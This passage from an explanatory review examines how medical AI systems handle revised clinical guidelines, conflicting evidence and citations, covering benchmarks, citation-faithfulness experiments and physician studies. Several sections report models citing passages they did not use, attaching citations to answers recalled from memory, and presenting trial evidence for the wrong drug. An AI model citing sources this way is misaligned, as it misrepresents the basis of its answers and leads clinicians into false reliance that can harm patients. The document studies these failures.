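| Fully incorporated the revision | 58.5 | 77.9 |

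The paper emphasises the gap between how often a model recognises a revision and how often it fully applies it, which is 32.3 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 20.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could narrow this gap by recognising fewer revisions, so the share of recognised revisions that it fully applies is a more useful measure of quality. If every fully applied revision was also recognised, that share is 64% for Qwen3-4B and 79% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

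Larger models generally scored higher, but within a model family the gap between recognition and full incorporation did not shrink significantly with size. Size may still have helped, since both could rise together without changing the gap. Models with medical training also had substantial gaps.

The gap was especially wide for replacements, which substitute different guidance for the old. However, there were only 73 replacements, so sampling error alone could move a rate near 50% by about 11 points in either direction. Differences in full incorporation across the 12 types were not statistically significant.

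These scores do not show how much the new guideline text contributed, because the researchers published the three outcomes only for the full-evidence condition. When Guan and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a multiple-choice test on 721 guideline changes, it chose the current recommendation 46% of the time without any documents. Some of its correct answers in ChronoEvo therefore probably match the new guideline by accident.

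The researchers also calculated a "revision gain" from F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the word overlap between two texts. They took the F1 between the model's answer and the updated recommendation, and subtracted the F1 between the earlier and updated recommendations. If the earlier recommendation scores 0.40 and the answer scores 0.65, the gain is 0.25. The gain was positive for 90.2% of the revisions.

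But this baseline is the old guideline's wording rather than the model's closed-book answer, so a model that already knew the new recommendation could achieve a positive gain without using the new passages. Scoring the closed-book and prior-only answers on the same three outcomes would show what the passages added.

### Outdated content and omissions

Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate the revision in 41.5% of its answers. Of all answers, 5.9% wrongly kept outdated guidance and 4.5% combined incompatible parts of the old and new recommendations. Outdated content therefore accounts for at most about one in seven incomplete answers. The rest must have left out or misstated part of the new guidance.

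This helps explain the weak effect of a second prompt, which told Qwen3-4B to give the updated evidence priority over conflicting or outdated guidance. With this prompt, outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose from 58.5% to 59.3%, which is not a statistically significant change. Eliminating outdated content entirely could have raised full incorporation by at most 5.9 points.

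The instruction to be concise may have caused some of the omissions. Models were less likely to fully incorporate a revision when the updated recommendation was longer, as one would expect if they were shortening their answers. A prompt that asks for every condition, threshold and exception could test this.

Qwen3-4B could have copied the outdated content from the earlier recommendation in the prompt rather than drawn it from parametric knowledge. The other two conditions can't distinguish between these sources because neither contains the new evidence. A fourth condition, with the new passages but without the earlier recommendation, would help. If the outdated content disappeared, it probably came from the prompt, but if it remained, parametric knowledge would be the better explanation.

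After adjusting for text length, the time between versions and other factors, the researchers found more outdated content when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation, the population or a procedure than when it added new guidance. Some of this difference arises because the earlier version lacked the added guidance, which leaves little old content for a model to keep.

### Does an incomplete answer matter?

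GPT-5 strongly influenced the results because it extracted the revisions, verified them and judged the answers. It checked each updated recommendation against the full guideline, but the models under test saw only supporting passages, so some references may include details missing from the prompt. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescored Qwen3-4B's answers and also found the gap, but it comes from the same company and applied the same definitions.

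Two surgeons, one orthopaedic and one cardiac, provided a better check. They independently rated 300 answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Fifty of the answers were chosen to add more examples of certain revision types, so the sample's rates do not represent the whole benchmark.

| Outcome | Surgeons' final rating (%) | Agreement between surgeons (%) | GPT-5's agreement with final rating (%) |
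|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the revision | 92.3 | 96.3 | 99.0 |
| Clinically correct | 79.3 | 86.0 | 89.7 |
| Fully incorporated the revision | 52.0 | 88.0 | 85.3 |

GPT-5 was more lenient than the surgeons on the same answers, putting full incorporation at 57.3%. The percentages imply that they disagreed on 44 answers. GPT-5 rated about 30 of these complete when the surgeons considered them incomplete, and the surgeons rated about 14 complete when GPT-5 did not. So an overly strict judge does not explain the gap.

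The surgeons' ratings show that requiring full incorporation penalises many clinically acceptable answers. They judged 144 answers incomplete, but only 61 of these clinically incorrect. The gap between recognition and full incorporation consists of 121 of the 144 answers. Between 60 and 83 of the 121 were clinically correct, depending on how the surgeons rated the other 23, which did not recognise the revision. At least 38 of the 121 were clinically incorrect.

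Across the full benchmark, the gap between recognition and clinical correctness is much smaller, at 10.6 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap may be a better estimate of how often a model recognises a change and still gives bad advice. But an answer can be consistent with a guideline and still omit something a doctor needs. Although the third answer in the obesity example is enough to diagnose obesity, a doctor who relied on it might not check for organ damage.

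Models in the cancer drug experiment also made errors even when they had the right evidence, but they had to judge how much weight a finding deserved. In ChronoEvo, the guideline's developers had already made that judgement.

### Giving models the old edition alone

The old recommendation had little influence in ChronoEvo, perhaps because the prompt also contained newer, dated evidence and an instruction to update. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested what happens when models receive only the old version. They wrote 630 patient scenarios about recent changes to *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference, and asked seven Gemini models for management plans.

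One of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also graded all the plans, including its own. The four-level scale runs from a major deviation, such as an unsafe dose, to full adherence, which also covers clinically appropriate alternatives. Unlike ChronoEvo's measure of full incorporation, the scale separates dangerous omissions from minor ones.

On average, 70.9% of the plans reached the top level without documents. Web search added 4.6 points and the updated edition added 15.0. Every model scored well below its no-document result when given the superseded edition.

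The two editions share a format and topic, so the difference in results between them is strong evidence that the models used the text. The old edition works like a counterfactual passage, except that it is a real document that a search could return.

Bergamaschi and colleagues had checked the grader against physicians' ratings, but not on these scenarios. They also warn that grading against detailed criteria may reward exhaustive answers. ChronoEvo's score for full incorporation may also reward them.

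### Old and new documents in one search

A real search can return old and new guidance together without indicating which is current. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of general questions, found that adding outdated passages to relevant ones substantially lowered accuracy and increased harmful outputs. It also found that providing only outdated passages was worse than providing no relevant information.

Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of biomedical search tools and repeated their questions about current guidelines. Accuracy fell by as much as 3.2 points and rose by as much as 5.6. In one failure, the search found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents and the model answered incorrectly. The researchers attribute such failures mainly to conflicts between the retrieved documents. To test that explanation, they would need to remove the other documents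 and ask again.

Retrieval can also help a model accept new advice without helping it reject old advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) paired 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes with invented outdated versions. Retrieving current guidance made the models more likely to endorse the current recommendations, but two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, became worse at rejecting the outdated ones.

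*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, November 2025), a study by researchers at Deakin and RMIT universities, examined contradictions among real abstracts. The researchers asked six questions about each of 1,476 medicines from Australia's drug regulator, such as how to use it and whether it has side effects. The reference answers came from the regulator's consumer leaflets.

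For each question, they selected up to 20 PubMed abstracts, with publication dates spread from 1975 to 2025. A classifier estimated how likely similar sentences in different abstracts were to contradict each other. The models then received five of these abstracts, chosen in one of three ways. The table gives the models' ROUGE-1 scores, multiplied by 100, which measure how many individual words an answer shares with the reference.

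| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 15.4 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemma-3 (270 million parameters) | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.4 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 15.6 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.3 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| **Average** | **13.1** | **11.8** | **11.4** |

Javadi and colleagues report that scores fall by an average of 18.2% between the most similar and most contradictory abstracts, but their published scores show a fall of about 12.6%. Roughly three quarters of that fall already appears with the least contradictory abstracts, probably because these were less relevant to the question. The researchers chose them for low contradiction rather than for similarity. Comparing the least and most contradictory sets is fairer, and the average score falls by only 3.5% between them.

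Even that small difference is hard to interpret. The prompt included an instruction to write "Insufficient evidence" if the question could not be answered from the abstracts. That answer could be the right response to contradictory abstracts, but it would share almost no words with the leaflet. The experiment also had no closed-book condition, so the scores do not show whether any set of abstracts helped.

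The study can't isolate the effect of outdated evidence either. The ranking for the "most similar" condition favoured newer abstracts, so the sets differed in age as well as relevance. High contradiction scores were more common among papers published after 2010, so the most contradictory abstracts were not necessarily old. Two abstracts can also disagree because they describe different patients, even if neither is out of date. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving models successive versions of one guideline, with and without dates, to see whether the models use the dates to choose between them.

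## Whether a cited passage shaped the answer

If a search returns two editions of a guideline, a doctor can use the citation to see which one the answer followed. This works only if the citation is faithful, meaning that the model relied on the cited passage. A passage can support an answer even if the model did not rely on it. Wallat and colleagues introduced this distinction for RAG citations and ran an experiment on it with general-knowledge questions.

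### Planting a statement in another passage

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia, and a search supplied five short passages for each. The test would run as follows on the septic shock question.

1. The model answers that the first drug should be norepinephrine and cites passage 1, a trial comparing the two drugs.
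2. The researchers copy the cited statement, here just "norepinephrine", to the end of another passage, such as the abstract on wound dressings.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in the prompt.
4. The researchers check whether the statement reappears and whether the model now cites the doctored passage for it.

Adding a stray word to the end of an abstract on wound dressings does not make it evidence about septic shock. If a model cites the abstract anyway, it has probably matched words instead of citing the source of its information. Wallat and colleagues altered three kinds of passage, and they treat such citations as a sign of post-rationalisation.

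| Passage that received the statement | Questions | Model cited it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12 |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57 |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55 |

### What the 57% counts

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. But the experiment only measured how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had doctored to attract a citation, so it does not show that 57% of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

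The old statement reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The 12% figure for random passages (116 of 936) covers only answers in which it reappeared. If the 57% figure does too, it is based on roughly 250 to 280 citations from one model.

Some of those citations may also have been reasonable, because a passage that the model had marked as relevant could support the statement even without the planted words. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one statement, so it may have cited the doctored passage alongside the original one. The random passages would not support the statement without the planted words, and they were cited at a much lower rate.

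The test also does not show where the answer came from. The model could have taken "norepinephrine" from passage 1 and then cited the wrong passage. Post-rationalisation could lead a model to cite the passage with the planted words, but so could careless citing of an answer that did come from the evidence.

### A smaller effect in a controlled repeat

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Each sentence of an answer had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping the original one. In one case, it named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

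They also compared each result with a control in which they planted nothing. The table shows how much more often the model cited the passage for the claim because of the planted words.

| Questions | Uncited passage from the search (points) | Passage from another question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 |

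The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers chose these passages because they were cited, so when they counted any citation of the passage, the rate was 100% without planted words. The rate of 79% to 90% with planted words is therefore not evidence that those words led the model to cite the passage. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted statement, so their 55% should not have this problem.

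The two studies' results on Natural Questions are close for unrelated passages (12% and 10.8%) but far apart for passages the search had returned for the question (57% and 14.0%). Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those whose wording did not reappear. The selected words reappeared in at least 60% of answers even with nothing planted, so counting only those answers would raise 14.0% to about 23% at most, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. The rule of one citation per sentence may explain more of it. Command R+ also writes its answer without citations before producing a version with them, which may make it more likely to match words.

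Khan and Bhuyan point out that, once the words are in the doctored passage, a model that cites it may instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this happened.

They also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards based mainly on correct answers. None cited significantly more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on RAGTruth.

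### Remembered dates with citations attached

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where the answer came from. They took questions whose answers contained a value such as a date, replaced that value wherever it appeared in the retrieved passages, and asked the questions again. The original value no longer appears in the prompt, so a model that repeats it has answered from parametric knowledge, while a model that gives the new value has used the passages.

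| Model | Answers from parametric knowledge (%) | Share of those with a citation (%) | Share of other answers with a citation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

When all four models answered from parametric knowledge, they cited passages almost as often as when they answered from the evidence, or more often. A citation therefore did not indicate that an answer had come from the evidence. In this test, a careful reader could still notice the problem, because the cited passage never contained the date in the answer. With the original passages, the citation would appear to support the answer even when the model had not used the passage.

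The percentages depend on how the passages were edited. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new date was two to five years from the original and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years from it. As with the drug doses in ClashEval, the model was more likely to reject a value that was far from the answer it gives without the passage. An earlier version of the test left the old dates in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

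These figures may also understate how often models rely on parametric knowledge in ordinary use. The test detects this reliance only when a model's answer contradicts the passage. A model that outputs the new date when the passage is changed may still have produced the old date from parametric knowledge when the passage agreed with it.

Abbas and colleagues then used a standard support checker, a classifier that estimates whether a passage implies a statement. It could not distinguish answers based on the passages from answers the model gave from memory. They consider this inherent to the problem, because a model that answers from memory selects a citation that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for unaltered passages, but the altered ones contradicted the remembered dates, so a competent checker should have detected the mismatch. The result also shows that the checker was poor at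 comparing dates.

### Looking inside the model

If a model cites a passage because it used it, changing the internal processing behind the answer should also affect the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for this link in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model each simple factual question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run to the other and measured whether the model became more likely to begin a citation.

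The model's decision whether to cite the document depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. In the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the model's internal representation of "Uganda" carried information about whether the document had mentioned Uganda. Replacing that representation could restore or remove the citation, even though the question's text was the same in both runs. The representation at the point where the model gave its answer mattered less.

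Strengthening the components involved in citing restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the correctness of the answers. This suggests that citing and answering are partly separate. But van Dort and Heuss traced how the model decided to cite, not how it produced the answer, so their suggestion that the two run in parallel is still a hypothesis. The main experiments also tested only one model, with one document at a time.

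### Audits of medical citations

None of these experiments used medical questions. Audits of medical citations have mostly checked whether the cited source supports the statement. That is still useful to know, because a doctor cannot use a citation to verify a statement that the source does not contain.

SourceCheckup, an automated audit from Stanford, divides each answer into statements and uses GPT-4 to check them against the cited pages. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with the physician consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. The developers tested five models on 1,200 questions, producing over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 with web search cited real pages, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in them. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

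In one example, GPT-4 recommended 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction, but the page it cited discussed only biphasic devices. Since 360 joules is a conventional setting for monophasic devices, the model may have recalled a correct figure and cited a page on a related subject.

Newer models still make many citation errors. Shin and colleagues had three of them write 270 cardiology reviews with web search and checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that 11.5% of the references were faulty for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were made-up references. In 77% of the errors, the reference gave a real PubMed number that belonged to a different article, so a reader who only checked that the number existed would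 have missed the mistake.

An automated checker did much better, catching 60 of the 62 faulty references among 270 that experts had also judged. Its specificity was 98.6%, which corresponds to three false alarms. The main count covers whether a reference identifies the right article, but not how often the right article supported the text.

Other audits count errors differently, so their rates should not be read as a trend. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 matched or beat senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, including some that accompanied correct, well-reasoned answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they gave, even when they could search. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models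 on the AAP in-service examination*, reviewers could fully verify about 62% of one GPT-5 setup's citations to articles but only 36% of its citations to books.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three things a reader needs to know about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A citation can pass all three tests even if the model never used the source.

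### Evidence about the wrong drug

Sometimes the passage that shapes an answer is about the wrong drug. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes answers that present the clinical evidence for one drug as evidence for another. For example, a doctor might ask about a newly approved drug and receive the trial results of an older drug for the same disease, with a real citation. Automated checks may miss the error because every figure can be traced to a genuine document.

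Thirteen models made this error at rates from 8% to 87% under the most adversarial conditions. Medical training did not prevent the error, and some medically trained models were among the worst, with rates up to 86.7%. A deployed system made the error for 7.8% of 740 drug-disease pairs and for 13.6% of the pairs with recently approved drugs. New drugs have fewer published trials, so a search may return little except evidence about similar drugs.

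When the researchers removed the specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents, this type of error disappeared and the models invented evidence instead. This suggests that the models had taken their claims from the documents. As with Claude Haiku 4.5's response to evidence about the wrong mutation, high utilisation led to a bad answer.

The researchers' checker, which compares the drug in the evidence with the drug in the question, found 98.7% of these errors, and 97.0% of its warnings were correct. It would miss evidence about the right drug in the wrong patients. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for reviewing medical answers, gives an example in which an answer justified a statin for a patient with an LDL cholesterol level of 195 mg/dL by citing guidance that excludes people above 190. The statin may still have been appropriate, but the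 cited guidance did not apply.

### Removing passages one at a time

To test whether a passage influenced a particular answer, a researcher can remove it and measure how much less probable the model finds that answer. This is leave-one-out attribution. The influence of passage *i* is

*p*(answer | all passages) − *p*(answer | all passages except *i*)

The answer stays fixed as passages are removed. For a prompt with *m* passages, *Jevidence* (2026) counts *m* + 1 runs of the model, one with all the passages and one with each passage left out in turn.

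Suppose the septic shock prompt contains three passages: a trial that favours norepinephrine (passage 1), a guideline that recommends it (passage 2), and the abstract on wound dressings (passage 3). These are invented probabilities that the model answers "norepinephrine".

| Passages in the prompt | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 3 only | 0.40 |
| 1 only, or 1 and 3 | 0.90 |
| 2 only, or 2 and 3 | 0.90 |
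| 1 and 2 | 0.92 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.92 |

Removing either passage 1 or passage 2 lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, and removing passage 3 has no effect. Removing passages 1 and 2 together lowers it to 0.40. Either of these two passages is enough to keep the probability high, so removing them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

ContextCite, another method that *Jevidence* describes, avoids much of this problem by removing random subsets of the text. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which parts remain. With only three passages, a researcher can use all eight combinations and compare the averages. The four prompts that include passage 1 average 0.91, and the four without it average 0.65, which gives passage 1 an influence of 0.26. Passage 2 also scores 0.26 and passage 3 scores 0. (ContextCite itself works with a transformed probability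 and favours solutions in which few passages matter.)

| | Remove one | All combinations | Cited in the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1, trial | 0.02 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Passage 2, guideline | 0.02 | 0.26 | No |
| Passage 3, wound dressings | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |

If the answer cites passages 1 and 3, the comparison shows that passage 1 influenced the answer but passage 3 did not. Not citing passage 2 is less serious, since passage 1 already supports the statement. Leave-one-out alone would have cast doubt on both citations.

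Sixteen passages can be kept or removed in 65,536 combinations, so in practice researchers test only a sample. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes ways to reduce the computing required, such as reusing earlier computations or substituting a smaller model. Replacing each removed passage with a placebo would keep changes in prompt length from affecting the result.

### When the model already knows the answer

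Testing combinations of passages can show that two passages duplicate each other, but not that a passage duplicates something the model learned in training. Suppose the model in the example gives "norepinephrine" a probability of 0.95 without any passages and 0.97 with all three. No passage can then score much above 0.02, however clearly it supports the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by training models on some of the information they later supplied as passages. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after this training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two sets of rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

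Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model already knows the information. That is reasonable if the aim is to find evidence for a reader, but if the aim is to measure what changed the answer, the score should fall when the model already knows the information, because the passage then makes less difference.

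Their results also show redundancy among passages. For one method, the top-ranked part of the text alone recovered 46% of the benefit of the full text, but removing it lost only 6%, because the other parts could supply most of the same information.

Abbas and colleagues tested leave-one-out on their altered dates, measuring how often it scored an answer based on the passages higher than one based on parametric knowledge. It did so 54% to 67% of the time across six models, where guessing would give 50%. Comparing the probability of the disputed date itself with and without any passages was more accurate, averaging 79%. But the researchers warn that this signal reflects what is in the model's parametric knowledge, which is not necessarily what the model used, because it can still take an answer from the passage when its parametric knowledge contains the same answer.

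### Rubrics that count agreement as use

Many evaluators judge from the finished answer whether the model used a passage, because this doesn't require rerunning the model. In *CiteEval* (2025), an evaluator assigns each sentence of an answer to a source. A sentence counts as "Retrieval" if the retrieved text fully or partly supports it. It counts as "Model" only if the evaluator can neither find its information in the question, the retrieved text or the rest of the answer nor reasonably infer it from them.

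These rules label knowledge the model already had as "Retrieval" whenever a passage agrees with it. The sentence about norepinephrine gets that label whether the passages raised its probability from 0.40 to 0.92 or from 0.95 to 0.97. The label describes where a reader can find the information, which may differ from where the model got it.

The MedGuard report also treats the use of evidence as something a reader can trace, so a good judgement refers to its sources and explains how they apply to the patient. This is a demanding standard for an explanation, and the patient with high cholesterol shows why it is useful. But a model could choose its answer without the evidence and write such an explanation afterwards, and a rubric that gives credit for a citation or a close paraphrase would count the explanation as use of the evidence.

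The table shows how the approaches would usually treat different cases.

| Case | Rubric based on agreement | Removing one passage | Removing all relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage taught the model the answer | Use | Large effect | Large effect |
| Two passages each gave the answer | Use | Little effect | Large effect |
| The model already knew the answer | Use | Little effect | Little effect |
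| The model applied evidence about the wrong drug | Use, if the evaluator misses the mismatch | Large effect | Large effect |

A doctor checking an answer may care more about the rubric's result than about whether the passage influenced the answer. A developer needs to know about that influence to predict whether the system will follow next year's guideline, because a model that answers from parametric knowledge may keep giving the old advice.

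*The Hallucination Dependence Index* (Gonehal, Wen and Novey) proposes measuring what fraction of a model's unsupported claims disappears when the model receives the evidence. Suppose two models write summaries with the evidence, and it supports 87% of the claims in each, leaving 13% unsupported. If 52% of the first model's claims were unsupported without the evidence, then providing it removed three quarters of the unsupported claims. If the second model's figure was already 13% without the evidence, providing it removed none, even though both models have the same agreement score of 87%.

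## Citations in the tools clinicians use

Doctors usually have to decide whether to follow a cited answer without knowing how the model produced it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in August 2026 with 46 physicians and an assistant called CORA. They did not alter the passages that CORA received, so their study is better evidence of how doctors respond to citations than of whether the model used the cited text.

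### What the physicians saw

CORA answers questions about skin disease. One language model searches 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, and judges whether the results are sufficient. If they aren't, it rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. A second model, Llama 4 Scout, receives the ten best passages, picks an answer option and lists the passages it used, so the citations are self-reported.

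Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. Every question had three steps.

1. The physician answered without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, and marked each passage as supporting or not supporting that answer.
3. The physician kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage and hid the source names. They asked physicians to judge whether the passages supported each answer, separately from whether the physicians thought it was right, and did not warn them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

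### Accuracy with and without CORA

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without help to 82.6% with CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one did worse.

The physicians all answered alone first, and no comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA or with only the textbook. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from having time to reconsider, but probably not much, because all 110 corrections were on questions that CORA had answered correctly. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician corrected the answer on a second look, although CORA's agreement with a mistake may also have discouraged a change.

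The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher than they did if they had copied its answer every time.

### Supportive citations as a warning sign

Three physicians rated the citations for 192 of the questions, and the researchers used the majority rating. At least one citation supported CORA's answer for 80.2% of these questions, but only 60.6% of individual citations were supportive. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8% when none did.

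| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supportive citation | 143 | 11 |
| No supportive citation | 25 | 13 |

A clinic that double-checked every answer without a supportive citation would check 38 answers and find 13 of the 24 errors. About one in three of the checked answers would be wrong, compared with one in fourteen of the rest. Missing support is therefore a useful warning, but the clinic would still miss 11 errors in answers with a citation that most of the raters had accepted.

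The link between support and correctness does not show that CORA used the passages. Guidelines and textbooks are mostly right, so an answer that agrees with them is usually right too, even if the model produced it from parametric knowledge and added the citation afterwards (post-rationalisation).

The model probably knew many of the answers from training, because the physicians' questions came from a collection built mostly from MedQA and MedMCQA. On the 2,207 questions in that collection for which the search system classified its results as sufficient, retrieval raised Llama 4's accuracy by only 1.4 points. Judging from the published figures, it would have scored about 85% without documents. Retrieval can change many answers and still produce a small net gain, if it corrects slightly more than it makes wrong. But many of the 143 answers that were both right and supported could have come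 from the model's memory and agreed with the documents by coincidence.

CORA's results on newer material are better evidence that retrieval helped. Chanda and colleagues wrote open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training ended and let CORA search older case reports. On the 437 questions with sufficient results, Llama 4 rose from 51.3% to 62.2% and GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%. The physicians did not see these questions.

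### When physicians followed wrong advice

Physicians who had answered wrongly switched to CORA's right answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%). Physicians who had answered correctly kept their answer despite CORA's wrong one in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Abandoned a right answer when CORA was wrong |
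|---|---|---|
| At least one supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When the citations looked weak, physicians rejected nearly all the wrong advice, but they also rejected two thirds of the right advice. When the citations looked supportive, they changed their answers almost as readily for wrong advice as for right advice.

The figure of 15 out of 23 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 53% for the share who kept their right answer. The researchers also did not control which citations looked supportive, so causation could be reversed. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to mark its citation as supportive, despite the instruction to judge the two separately. Chanda and colleagues propose to settle this with an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with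 a passage that supports the answer, one that contradicts it, one that only matches the topic, or no passage.

They also argue that sources can only appear to support a wrong answer, which assumes the sources are correct. An outdated guideline can fully support a wrong answer, and a physician who reads it correctly will still be misled. A system could flag passages that only appear to support an answer because they match its topic, but an outdated guideline has to be removed or marked as superseded.

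In this study, physicians more often went wrong by rejecting CORA's correct advice (61 cases) than by abandoning a correct answer when CORA was wrong (17). The ratio would change with a less accurate system or harder questions, and changing a correct treatment decision to a wrong one may do more harm than failing to correct a wrong one.

Physicians in the study also had to read every citation before deciding, which busy doctors may not do. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which people said they trusted an answer more when it had citations, even if the citations were chosen at random.

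### OpenEvidence in practice

OpenEvidence is a commercial service that answers clinicians' questions with cited medical literature. Patel and colleagues described its use in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent it about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*.

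About a third of physicians' questions were about treatment, and 13.9% were about diagnosis. Depending on specialty, 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions were about fields other than their own, with the highest share in emergency medicine. CORA's participants worked in dermatology and answered dermatology questions, but still gave up correct answers when a citation looked convincing. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar field is less likely to start with the correct answer, and may find it harder to notice that a cited study doesn't apply.

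The *JAMA* study did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether patients benefited. Jeannot (2026) notes in *OpenEvidence* that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the JAMA Network licenses content to the platform. The accompanying editorial warned that a reference does not guarantee that the system interpreted the study correctly or that the study applies to the patient.

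Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found errors of both kinds in OpenEvidence. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose, and answered a question about managing miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from a Wisconsin association of health librarians, adds that earlier evaluations had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources. The team tested specific questions about drug treatment, so the results don't show how often such errors occur. Bergsbaken recommends using such tools alongside other resources.

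### A dispute over the quality of its answers

Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone that compared OpenEvidence and a rival, UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on exam questions, a health benchmark and 100 questions based on physicians' real queries. Physicians judged the answers to the last set without knowing which system had written each one. OpenEvidence replied angrily to the study.

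OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws". It objected that the benchmark questions could have been in the general models' training data, a concern the peer reviewers had also raised. It also said that it had refused the researchers' request for an API, which would let other software send questions to the service, and that they had planned to use it to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the study and its disclosures.

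The objection about training data is reasonable for the exam questions but much weaker for the 100 questions based on real queries, which the researchers added in response to the reviewers. A later preprint found the opposite, ranking OpenEvidence first, but the company helped develop and run the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

Neither comparison can show whether OpenEvidence uses the literature it cites, because both judged only finished answers. The wider research is also limited. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review that searched for studies up to January 2026, found eleven and described the evidence as heterogeneous.

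### What outsiders cannot test

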